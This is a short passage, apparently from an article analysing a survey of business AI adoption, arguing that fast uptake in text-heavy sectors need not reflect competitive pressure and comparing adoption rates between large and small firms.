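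Fast adoption is not evidence that rivals are forcing one another to adopt. The leading sectors work mostly with text, numbers and code, which AI handles well, and they might have adopted it just as quickly without any competition for rank. The survey also counts a law firm that uses AI to schedule meetings the same as one that uses it to write court filings. A more useful survey would record which tasks a firm has delegated and whether anyone still checks the results.

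Larger firms are also more likely to use AI. In the spring, 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with less than 20 percent of those with four or fewer. The rate among firms with fewer than 20 employees hardly changed over six months. If small law firms and advertising agencies are equally slow to adopt AI, they may lose clients to larger rivals, whose gains will last until the small firms catch up.
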